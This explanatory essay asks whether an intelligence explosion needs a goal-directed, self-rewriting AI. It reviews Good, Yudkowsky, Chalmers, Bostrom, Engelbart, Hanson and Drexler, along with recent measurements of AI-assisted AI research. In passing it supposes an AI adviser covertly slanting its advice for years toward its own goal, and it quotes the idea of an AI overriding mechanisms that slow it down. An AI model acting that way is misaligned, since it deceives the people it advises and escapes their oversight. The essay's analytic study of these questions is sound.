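# Does an intelligence explosion require a goal-directed AI that improves itself?

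## What is an intelligence explosion, and where does a goal-directed agent come into it?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that AI itself drives. AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed up the development of better systems, those systems speed it up further, and years of progress happen in months or less. The phrase goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, whose definition is the earliest in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a collection by the economist Cunningham (2026). By September 2026 the phrase had reached the business press, where *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported a warning from AI pioneers and executives that the world is not ready for an intelligence explosion.

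People can mean different things by "intelligence explosion". In the older picture, a single program with goals reads its own source code, works out how a better version would reason, and rewrites itself, because a smarter version would be more likely to achieve those goals. The rewritten program then does the same, only faster. In the newer picture, the staff of a laboratory train a language model, N, and use it to write code, run experiments and check results while they train its successor, N+1. They then use N+1 to help develop N+2. Model N doesn't need to have the goal of building a better model, because the staff already have it.

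Both pictures contain a feedback loop in which AI's current abilities help produce its later ones. They differ in who wants the improvement, whether the system doing the work is also the one being improved, and whether anybody has to approve the next step. If the loop is enough for an explosion, a laboratory of this kind could have one. If an explosion also requires a program with goals, the laboratory would have to build such a program first.

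### Basic terms

The self-rewriting program is called a seed AI. Its designers build it to understand and rewrite its own code, so that it becomes more intelligent mainly by modifying itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, set out the idea in a 2007 book chapter. Contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, describe it in much the same way. They list neural networks, the kind of system behind today's language models, among the designs that would have a harder time improving themselves.

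A goal-directed agent chooses its actions for their expected effect on outcomes it favours, across situations and over time. A task-directed system also plans and acts, but only to finish a job it has been given. Engineers train a predictor to predict data, such as the next word of a text, rather than to bring about an outcome. Suppose a training run crashes and each of these systems gets the error log. The predictor continues the log with the lines most likely to come next. The task-directed system finds the fault, repairs it and stops. The goal-directed agent repairs the fault if a working run serves its goals, and may then do something nobody asked for. Real products don't fit neatly into these categories, because companies usually train a language model first as a predictor and then to carry out tasks.

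Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Some writers measure it by AI capability and others by economic growth. LessWrong's contributors define a hard takeoff as an abrupt, local jump in capability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose 2018 definition Cunningham quotes, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. If a jump happened inside one company and took a while to affect the economy, it would be a hard takeoff by the LessWrong definition on the day it happened, but Christiano's definition could not yet classify it as slow or fast.

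Some economists also use "intelligence explosion" more strictly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Suppose capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. All the doublings fit into 24 months, so capability passes every finite level by then. If the doublings instead take twelve months, six, four, three and so on (twelve divided by the number of the doubling), growth still speeds up without limit, but the times add up to more than any fixed span, so capability stays finite on every date. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones called the first kind of growth a "Type II" growth explosion and the second kind "Type I". No physical process reaches infinity, so the strict sense describes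 equations. The looser sense, years of progress in months, covers growth that follows either series for a while, as well as a temporary spurt.

### One phrase, several meanings

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the usual name for the loop, but people use the term differently. Everyone agrees that it refers to feedback from what models can do to how models improve. In a note for METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found three uses. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use RSI for any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models in the newsletter Interconnects, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, reserve it for full autonomy.

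Willison (2026), a software developer with a long-running weblog, defines RSI broadly as "when AI systems help train their successors", and by that standard the laboratory with its models N and N+1 qualifies. Cunningham and colleagues observe that if RSI means only that a technology contributes to its own improvement, almost every technology since the dawn of humanity qualifies. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, gives the examples of smiths who used iron to make more iron and railways that carried the materials for laying more railways. He calls this weak recursion. He defines strong recursion as a technology that can autonomously plan and execute the development of its successor, and he knows of no case of it in history.

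Lambert uses a different standard in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He calls self-improvement recursive only if models keep producing better models, each generation brings a bigger gain than the last, and friction doesn't cancel out the gains. He accepts that models already help with their own improvement, but he expects human supervision, limited computing power and the complexity of the work to keep progress closer to linear than exponential, so he doesn't call it recursive.

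Autonomy and acceleration can each occur without the other. An AI might do all the research without human help and still progress ever more slowly, if each new idea takes more work to find than the last. Each advance might also speed up the next while people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the term "self-sustaining acceleration" to RSI, and define it as AI progress speeding up although outside inputs, such as human labour and the computing power for training, do not grow. This definition allows people to keep contributing, as long as the amount of human labour stays constant.

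An argument from October 2026 shows how much can depend on the definition of RSI. METR had studied Anthropic's research and judged that the company was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, concluded that Anthropic had "largely met its own definition" of RSI. Ball took the same finding as good evidence of weak recursion but saw almost no sign of the strong kind, because he suspected that human researchers very often specified the tasks. Woodhouse is mistaken under the definition that Favaro and Clark had published in June in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *When AI builds itself* defines RSI as an AI that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and a doubled pace does not establish that. He may have been thinking of the definition of "dramatically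 accelerated progress attributable to AI" in Anthropic's safety policy, which concerns speed and which Anthropic had disclosed it might soon meet. Woodhouse and Ball could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether RSI had begun, whereas measurements could refute Lambert's forecast of near-linear progress.

### Three properties of the seed AI

A seed AI improves itself, pursues its own goals, and needs no human involvement. Each of these properties can occur without the other two, although the older account of an intelligence explosion combines them.

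An AI can work on AI without choosing its own goals, as it does in a test that Anthropic runs with every new version of Claude, its family of language models. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. "Self-improvement" is a loose term for this, since the code trains a small model and not Claude, but it is equally loose for the laboratory scenario, where model N works on a successor without changing itself.

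It is easier to imagine an AI that has goals but doesn't improve itself than to document one. Suppose an AI adviser came to favour one company's survival and slanted its advice to that end for years. It would be a goal-directed agent that never changed its own code, and its efforts would achieve nothing unless people took the advice. Humans are a real parallel, since they have goals in the fullest sense but, as Ball remarks, do not design their children's brains to be superior to their own.

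Anthropic gave a group of Claude-based agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. They were not trying to make themselves more capable. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the agents worked without humans only after the problem was set and before the results were scored. The result also failed to transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

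A laboratory that uses model N to help train model N+1 has only the first ingredient, AI working on AI. It runs a human-led loop, in which AI does part of the research while people set priorities, judge results and decide what to train. Once AI does all the research needed to produce its successor, the loop is fully automated. Removing people from the loop does not by itself give the AI any goals. The two are easy to confuse because "autonomous" can mean either "without supervision" or "for reasons of its own".

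### What "intelligence" measures

Part of the disagreement sits in the word "intelligence". Yudkowsky has described it as optimization power, the ability to steer the world towards outcomes that rank high in one's preferences, and in 2008 he proposed a way to count it. Rank all the outcomes that could have happened, find the share of them at least as good as the one the system achieved, and take the negative logarithm:

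optimization power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes would have been as good or better, the system exerted 10 bits of optimization, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. On this account, intelligence is skill at getting what one ranks highly, and an intelligence explosion looks like an explosion in the power of agents.

Engineers also score a predictor in bits. They take −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, and average over a text. A model scores 2 bits on a word it gave a probability of one quarter and 1 bit on a word it gave a half, so lower is better. The calculation uses only the text and the model's probabilities. It requires no ranking of outcomes, and a model can improve at it indefinitely without favouring any state of the world over another.

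Skill at research tasks is another candidate, and the one economists of AI mostly use. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time, or by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In their basic loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which produces better algorithms. None of the variables stands for goals, so one can state the feedback argument without an agent. It is less clear whether the feedback would be as strong without one. They allow that human labour could become a bottleneck if AI lacks "taste", the researcher's sense of what is worth trying. If taste turned out to depend on having goals, agents would matter to the argument after all.

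Optimization power doesn't settle the matter for the other side either. The formula requires a ranking of outcomes but doesn't specify whose ranking it is. In Anthropic's speed test, people supply the ranking (faster is better, provided the checks still pass), and Claude's 52-fold speedup is a good deal of optimization by that standard. A task-directed system can therefore have optimization power with a ranking that people supply. In the older picture, the ranking belongs to the AI and outlasts the task.

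### Three jobs for an agent

In the argument for an explosion, an agent with goals might supply the motive, the competence, or an escape from human delay.

An intelligence explosion needs something that wants AI to keep getting better, and in the older picture this is a goal-directed AI. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, claimed in 2007 that any system acting rationally "will want to self-improve itself". But a laboratory already has researchers, investors and competitors who want better AI, so they supply the motive whether or not the model has one. The remaining question about motive is whether an AI's own would push harder than theirs, or in a different direction.

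Perhaps nobody, human or machine, can do research well over months without caring where it leads, because a researcher has to choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. According to Anthropic's account of Claude, people still supply the goal even where they no longer need to supply the method, and large gaps in performance persist when Claude has to use judgement in choosing goals. That evidence fits this view, but choosing goals well may instead be a skill that training on tasks will instil, without the standing goals that define an agent. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on a goal-directed agent only if choosing well requires such goals.

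Human delay is the simplest of the three. People read slowly, sleep and hold meetings, and at Anthropic human review of code became a new bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. An agent that acts without waiting for approval would avoid this delay, but so would a system without goals, if its owners stopped checking its work and it could continue well enough alone. Goals therefore help with delay only if an agent is the only kind of system that can run the research unattended, which is again the question about competence.

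## Did the early arguments depend on an AI that wants to improve itself?

I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom argued for an intelligence explosion before any language model could help build its successor. To see how much their arguments depend on an AI that has goals and rewrites itself, one can list each argument's premises, delete every mention of the AI's goals or self-modification, and check whether the conclusion still follows.

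### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good had described the idea by 1959, according to a timeline by Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, but the version people quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It is very short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
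3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good doesn't mention what the machine wants, and it designs other machines rather than rewriting itself. His one remark about its character is a condition on a further claim, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Bostrom (2014) quotes this condition in *Superintelligence*, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's argument for the explosion itself doesn't require the machine to be docile.

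Good moves from what the machine *could* design to what *would* happen. For that to follow, somebody has to put the machine to work designing machines, and Good doesn't say who. The machine might do this itself, but his argument works equally well if the people who built it do.

Good's definition also includes any goals that research requires, so he doesn't have to assume them separately. A machine that beats everyone at all intellectual activities must also beat them at choosing problems and at knowing when to give up on one. If nobody can do that without goals of their own, then Good's machine has goals. But his argument applies only to a machine that is already superhuman at every intellectual activity, so it doesn't cover a model that is excellent at writing code and mediocre at choosing experiments.

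Good's argument doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". People built the first ultraintelligent machine, so a machine that is better than people at design can presumably improve on it. That is only one improvement, and an explosion requires the process to continue. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes this explicit, with the first AI creating a second, the second a third, and so on. Good doesn't discuss how large the later gains will be. Suppose the first machine scores 100 for design ability and builds one that scores 150, which builds one that scores 175, with each gain half as large as the last. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 200.

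J. S. Hall, who wrote about programs that improve themselves, argued that if people can eventually build an AI that is their equal, that AI can build another of the same level. Hall noted that it doesn't follow that either can improve without limit. Good's argument gets further because it starts from a machine that is better than people, but it still depends on an unstated premise about returns.

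### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky developed his argument in several texts between 2001 and 2008. Put together, the steps are roughly these:

1. People build an AI with some general intelligence that can read, understand and change its own code.
2. Improving that code is a programming problem, so the AI can work on it as it would on any other.
3. Each success makes the AI better at finding the next improvement.
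4. A process that works on itself in this way will almost certainly either stall or run away.
5. Evolution didn't stall on the way to the human brain, and science hasn't stalled since, so an AI that is clever enough to get going probably won't stall either.
6. At some point, therefore, an AI will go far beyond human intelligence within weeks or hours.

In one of his examples, somebody gives an AI the ordinary task of writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself and start its next task with a better memory.

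Removing the AI's goals does little to weaken the argument, because in the example somebody gives the AI the problem. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, likewise expected a young seed AI to begin by improving small parts of itself, using performance measures supplied by its programmers. He allowed that the process might not need general cognition, since evolution had produced general intelligence without any. This disturbed him because he could not see how to give such a system anything like human morality.

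Yudkowsky brought up goals again in his 2008 replies to readers. One reader asked how the AI would know that one memory algorithm was better than another, since an algorithm might be better at storing and worse at retrieving. Yudkowsky answered that a reasonably sophisticated AI would judge each part of itself by what it contributed to the AI's goals, and that if the AI couldn't do this, human programmers would probably dominate development. Another reader suspected that some negative feedback would slow the process down. Yudkowsky asked why the AI wouldn't "just stomp on the mechanism". An agent that wanted to improve might well do so, but a task-directed system would do so only if the mechanism got in the way of its task. Laboratory staff can choose the measures and remove the obstacles themselves, but only at human speed.

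Removing self-modification weakens the early arguments more, because three of their claims depend on it. An AI that understands its own code can improve it by reasoning, whereas evolution had to try random changes. Each cycle can also be very short, since the AI edits an existing program instead of training a new one. The explosion stays in one place because nobody can rewrite human brains in the same way.

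If the AI designs a separate successor instead of improving itself, its improvements still feed back into the ability to make improvements, so the loop continues. But the forecast that an intelligence explosion would take weeks or hours needs a new argument, because someone now has to pay for the successor and wait while it trains.

In 2002, Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, a fixed improver adds to a growing stock, as human brains have added to culture while staying much the same. In strong self-improvement, additions to the stock make the improver more intelligent. (Ball's "strong recursion" differs because it requires autonomy.) A laboratory that uses model N+1 to work on N+2 falls between the two, because its models improve while its staff's brains stay the same.

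He expected people to be involved at first, too. He divided development into stages according to who does the improving. In the third stage, the AI may have taken over a significant part of the work, but progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity. In the fourth, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kind of improvements, but the programmers are better at it or have more time. Later, progress can continue without any programmers. So by 2002, the seed AI picture already included a period of human-led improvement before the explosion.

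#### Stall or run away?

The claim that a process applied to itself either stalls or runs away has the most to do with speed. Yudkowsky made it in a December 2008 post, and LessWrong's summary of that post calls the likelihood of progress on a human scale "unbelievably low". He gave the idea a simple mathematical form in a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the same debate. It replaces a process whose output depends on elapsed time, y = F(t), with one whose rate of progress depends on the progress already made, dy/dt = F(y). For example, if the owner of a bond that pays $10 a year spends the interest, the total interest received rises by $10 a year, but if the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the total grows exponentially.

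Yudkowsky also gave examples of systems that stall. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can optimize its own code. It gets faster once, by perhaps 50%, and never improves again. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, contained rules for changing its own rules. Some of the changed rules worked better and produced a few further changes, but then the improvement stopped. Both systems modify themselves, so self-modification isn't enough for an intelligence explosion.

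But stalling and exploding are not the only possibilities. Let dy/dt = yᵖ, starting from y = 1:

- If p = 2, y becomes infinite at t = 1.
- If p = 1, growth is exponential and y reaches about 22,000 at t = 10.
- If p = ½, y reaches 36 at t = 10 and goes on rising, although its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

Every value of p between 0 and 1 gives a curve like the last one, so the middle ground covers a range of values. Claiming that the returns to AI research fall outside that range requires evidence about that research. A reply under *Sustained Strong Recursion* said it was an open question which kinds of AI would add a power to the growth equation in this way.

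Yudkowsky did not think such equations could describe a self-improving AI, and he argued from evolutionary history instead. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and evolution did not need ten times as long for each new step in hominid intelligence. He concluded that even a blind search had met no diminishing returns up to the human level. One reader objected that conditions may have favoured intelligence only temporarily, and that we notice the lucky run because it produced us. Even without that problem, the evidence is about how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, which doesn't transfer directly to AI research.

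### Chalmers's extendible methods

Chalmers replaced self-rewriting with something much broader. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) contains two linked arguments, which one can condense as follows:

1. If people create human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. Soon afterwards they will be able to extend the method.
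3. Extending it will produce an AI more intelligent than any human.
4. That AI will create another that is more intelligent again by at least as large a step, which will do the same, and so on.
5. Enough of these steps lead to AI far beyond human intelligence.

Machine learning is an extendible method, because the people who trained a system can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary human reproduction isn't, because parents can't easily adjust it to have cleverer children. Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters", his term for anything that stops systems from using the abilities they have.

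No premise in Chalmers's argument mentions an AI that edits its own code, and people carry out the first extension themselves. Unlike Good, Chalmers also deals with shrinking gains. He requires each step to be at least as large as the first, which excludes a series like 100, 150, 175. To support the claim that the steps will be that large, he offers what he calls a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He lists diminishing returns among the obstacles that could make the thesis false.

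Wants come in through the defeaters. Governments or the public might actively prevent the next step, or the AI systems might be disinclined to take it, perhaps because their designers made them so. Chalmers thought that obstacles of motivation were likelier to prevent an explosion than obstacles of capacity. So an AI's goals appear in his argument mainly as something that could stop the process. A system without goals can't be unwilling to build its successor, and its owners' wishes then decide the matter. (Omohundro's claim that rational systems will want to improve themselves would, if true, make disinclination less likely.)

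Step 4 assumes that each AI creates the next, while in today's laboratories people and models create it together. One can restate the step with "the AI and its human colleagues" as the creator, but the improvements from one AI to the next may then get smaller, because only the AI is becoming more intelligent.

### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

The fourth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the argument in its most general form:

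rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power here means the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. (Yudkowsky's measure in bits has the same name but is a different quantity.) Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom adds up the effort from three sources, namely the system itself, the project that is building it, and the rest of the world, whose chip designers and computer scientists contribute without belonging to the project. As premises:

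1. Intelligence improves faster when more design effort goes into it, and more slowly when recalcitrance is higher.
2. At first most of the effort comes from people.
3. As the system becomes more capable, it contributes more effort of its own.
4. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main cause of its further improvement.
5. If recalcitrance doesn't rise too quickly, improvement then accelerates.

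Bostrom's illustration is a seed AI, but the equation doesn't depend on one. Effort counts whether an AI makes it for its own reasons or because an engineer asked. Effort that goes into a successor also counts, provided that "the system" means all of a laboratory's models taken together. A laboratory could pass the crossover while its staff still approved every training run, because the crossover depends on who does the work.

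In a simplified case, improvement speeds up smoothly from the first day, with no abrupt change at the crossover. Suppose people contribute a constant 9 units of effort, the AI contributes as many units as its intelligence, which starts at 1, and recalcitrance is set so that intelligence rises at a yearly rate equal to the total effort. The AI does 10% of the work at the start and reaches half, the crossover, after about seven months, when its intelligence is 9. After two years its intelligence is about 65, compared with 19 if people had done all the improving.

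Crossing it doesn't guarantee an explosion either. If recalcitrance rises as fast as total effort, intelligence goes up by the same amount every year, however much of the work the AI does. Unlike Good's argument, Bostrom's equation allows for diminishing returns, but it doesn't specify how large they are.

### Did anyone expect a seed AI?

The early arguments depend less on a self-rewriting agent than their reputation suggests. In 2022, a dispute arose over whether the people who made them thought so too. It centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded as the Singularity Institute.

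Critics had asked why MIRI spent so much time on recursive self-improvement. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, answered that around 2008 MIRI was arguing with people who thought that AI could not get far beyond humans, or that growth would continue as usual if it did. On their account, recursive self-improvement was a reason to believe that "sufficiently smart AI will rapidly improve to heights that leave humans in the dust". They say this was the weighty conclusion, not "expect seed AI". They accept that a seed AI was probably Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning took off.

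A commenter replied that this leaves out an important fact, that the Singularity Institute intended to build a seed AI. The commenter cited the institute's website from about 2006 and a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". Self-improvement was therefore part of the institute's plan as well as an argument against sceptics.

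The commenter has the better evidence on the history. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky treated a single seed AI becoming superintelligent as the "default" scenario. He wrote that a cautious engineer should plan for a very fast takeoff even if it is unlikely, but that he thought it the most likely outcome anyway. In 2002 he wrote that he was pursuing general cognition as a means to seed AI. LessWrong's *Seed AI* page lists the Singularity Institute among the organisations that were trying to create one. Soares says he joined the field only in 2013 or 2014.

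Soares and Bensinger are right, however, that one can expect an intelligence explosion without assuming that an AI will plan to improve itself. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing from the same institute, defined an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Their definition doesn't require any AI to rewrite its code.

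Their claim that events have vindicated the argument is harder to accept. They point to AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned board games by playing against itself and far surpassed human players. AlphaZero shows that a machine needn't stop at the human level, but it didn't do AI research, so it isn't evidence that AI will make such research much faster. Another commenter pressed them on this, asking why AI should be especially good at advancing AI when its software engineering ability seemed to be developing much like its other abilities.

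### Does the argument apply to deep learning?

The idea of a seed AI came from a guess about how people would create AI. Soares and Bensinger recall that in 2003 neither deep learning nor anything else worked very well, so it was reasonable to think that researchers would first have to understand intelligence. They could then write a small, clean program that would take over the work of improving itself. Good had also assumed that designers would need to know more about the human brain or human thought. Instead, researchers found ways to train capable systems without understanding much about how those systems think.

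In April 2023 DragonGod, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, argued that this change makes seed AI-style improvement largely irrelevant. Training finds a neural network's abilities by something like a search and stores them in a huge number of numerical weights, rather than in modules written by a programmer that somebody could read and replace. An AI that inspected its own weights would find it very hard to locate and fix a flaw the way a programmer might fix a line of code. DragonGod thought a model might eventually manage it, but only long after AI had become dangerous or had transformed the world in other ways.

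DragonGod did expect feedback, since AI could help train more capable successors. But training the largest models costs tens of millions to billions of dollars, and each generation would require spending on that scale. DragonGod also expected each further increase in computing power to add less capability than the one before. DragonGod concluded that the jump from roughly human to far superhuman AI would take years, perhaps decades, and that people who had expected it to take days because of recursive self-improvement should change their minds. DragonGod admitted to not having a technical understanding of machine learning and asked for corrections.

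The best reply was that DragonGod had misidentified the source code. A network's weights resemble compiled code, the unreadable version of a program that a computer runs. The source code is what people write to produce the weights, such as the network's design and the training procedure. An AI can read and improve that code without understanding the weights. DragonGod answered that such improvements wouldn't help much. Claude's 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test suggests that they can help a lot, at least with speed. It doesn't show that a large model trained with improved code would be much more intelligent.

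Another commenter pointed out that an AI can become more capable without changing itself, by writing tools. People are bad at solving large logic puzzles in their heads, but they invented computers and wrote programs that solve them quickly. A cleverer AI could write better tools and use them to extend its own reasoning. Yudkowsky and Hanson had raised the same possibility for people in their exchange about the inventor Douglas Engelbart (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*).

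Others replied that an AI might learn to predict the effects of changing its weights, much as AI has learned to predict how proteins fold. This is the only reply in defense of the original seed AI, and the most speculative. DragonGod doubted that an AI could work out which changes to make without doing roughly the same computation as training.

One commenter described a loop that would work with existing methods. An AI proposes designs for new AI systems, and the laboratory trains them and runs a large set of tests to find the best. Nobody needs to understand the weights, and the AI needs no goal beyond proposing a good design. But the commenter estimated that the search would take several thousand attempts at more than $2 million each, or several billion dollars at least, and concluded that an explosion could not happen without far more computing power than existed in 2023.

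## Can people using better tools set off the same feedback loop?

In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed a feedback loop with no artificial agent in it. His report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, was a plan for using computers to make people better at solving problems. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defines augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. Engelbart treated the person, equipment, language, working methods and training as one system, and he hoped to improve every part of it.

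His plan created feedback by making the team that built the tools their first users. A better text editor would help the team write its next program, which might be an even better editor. People supplied the goals and the judgement, and did all of the inventing. If a loop like this could run fast enough, an intelligence explosion would not require a seed AI or any other kind of AI agent.

### Why didn't Engelbart's team pull ahead?

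Robin Hanson brought up this history in 2008, during his debate with Yudkowsky. He had imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools would improve one another so quickly that the company could more or less take over the world. Engelbart's team was the closest real case he knew of. Its members understood long before most people what computer tools would look like, and in 1968 they showed the public the mouse, videoconferencing, email and linked documents. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson observed that the team's tools hadn't made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

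His explanation was that a useful tool takes not only a few key insights but also thousands of small ones, which "usually accumulate from a large community of tool builders and users". He doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern tools would have helped Engelbart much. Hanson asked why we should expect a small team of AI minds to rapidly improve themselves and take over the world if Engelbart's team couldn't.

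Yudkowsky (2008), in *Engelbart*, argued that the human brain limits how much people gain from better tools. Engelbart's tools helped with the visible part of thinking, such as typing words and moving them around, but most of the work happens in parts of the brain that people can't observe by introspection. If Engelbart expected a word processor to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold the share of their effort that went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. The same would apply to inventing software if programmers have their good ideas in the shower and use the computer only to type them up.

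Yudkowsky borrowed a quantity from nuclear physics, k, to describe how much further improvement each improvement causes. In a chain reaction, k is the average number of new fissions that one fission sets off. If each gain in productivity leads to another gain k times as large, and k is below 1, then (adding the percentages rather than compounding them):

total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − k)

With a first gain of 50% and k = 0.2, the later gains are 10%, 2%, 0.4% and so on, for a total of 62.5%. If k is 1, the gains stay the same size, and if it is above 1, each is bigger than the last. Hanson had asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with 1950s tools, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that even a 50% rise shouldn't impress anyone much, unless it led to tools that raised productivity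 again.

He also pointed out that a small team gets most of its progress from outside. If it produces only 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. Engelbart's team could write better software, but it couldn't improve the chips or the electricity supply that the software depended on.

The history doesn't show which of these explanations is right. It covers a single team that ran out of money, and to an outsider a shortage of small insights would have looked much the same as a shortage of better brains.

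Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky denied that computer tools help people make better computer tools. Programmers use one language to write the interpreter for another, and engineers use software to help design chips. Yudkowsky called the spread of Engelbart's inventions "a broad slow cascade" that became part of ordinary economic growth. So people with tools kept a feedback loop going for decades, and it neither stalled nor led to runaway growth. Yudkowsky could answer that this was only weak self-improvement, because their brains stayed the same.

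Much of the disagreement was about whether one team could advance faster than the rest of the world. That matters a great deal for who ends up with power, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require one team to pull ahead, because a whole industry could speed up together.

### What if the tools do some of the thinking?

Yudkowsky's explanation implies that how much a tool strengthens the feedback loop depends on how much of the hidden work it takes over. A program that speeds up typing adds almost nothing, but one that suggests a hypothesis, finds the flaw in an experiment or flags a result that looks too good to be true could add a lot. He allowed for this, writing that it would be "a different story" if UberTool were a mind and could automate more and more of the outside world's intellectual labour.

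He put this in terms of a mind, but his argument depends on labour being automated. A language model that does a third of the inventing falls between Engelbart's mouse and the mind Yudkowsky imagined, and it needn't be goal-directed. On his account, k should rise as such tools take over more of the inventing, even though human brains haven't been changed.

Hanson's explanation implies that tools for cognitive work will also depend on many small insights from many users. Progress might still be fast, but a laboratory with the best research tools would still need other people's ideas, and its competitors would keep up. Hanson found support in the lesson Douglas Lenat drew from EURISKO, the program that changed its own rules and then stalled. Lenat concluded that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and he started the Cyc project to enter common knowledge by hand. If knowledge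 matters more than design, an AI gains less by redesigning itself.

Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc as a collection of labels with almost no real knowledge behind them. Language models have since learned a great deal from text, which suggests that Lenat was right that knowledge is important and Yudkowsky was right that typing it in was the wrong way to supply it. Language models also complicate Hanson's point about communities. A laboratory can have thousands of copies of a model use a new tool and collect reports of any problems the same day. But the copies will tend to overlook the same things, so they may be a poor substitute for thousands of different people.

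### Drexler's AI services

Yudkowsky had remarked that the web would probably work much better if its average user were Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about linked documents in the 1980s. A decade later Drexler worked out what a loop made of tools would look like if the tools were AI systems. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, called his model comprehensive AI services. A service here is a system that performs a bounded task on request, such as translating a document, and then stops. His argument goes roughly like this:

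1. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips.
2. None of these tasks requires competence at everything, so a separate service can perform each one.
3. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate or speed up all human tasks, a few at a time.
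4. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so AI can automate or speed up those too.
5. Automating them produces better AI, which makes it easier to automate the rest.
6. Developing a new service is itself one of the tasks, so the whole collection can come to do anything people ask for, even if no member of it can.

Suppose one service searches for network designs and another writes the code for experiments. The first finds a better design, and engineers use it to retrain the second. The second now writes faster code, so the first can test twice as many designs in a week. Each has improved the other, but neither has changed itself, and neither needs any idea of the whole. Drexler calls this recursive technology improvement. In the slides for a talk in January 2019, Drexler's *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he put the sixth step as a slogan: "The 'C'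 in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a single system that can do any intellectual task.)

By 2019, researchers had already used machine learning to find better training algorithms and network components. People still had to define the range of possibilities for the machine to search, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. But he thought even narrow automation could greatly speed up research, because people's ideas would take less time to build and test.

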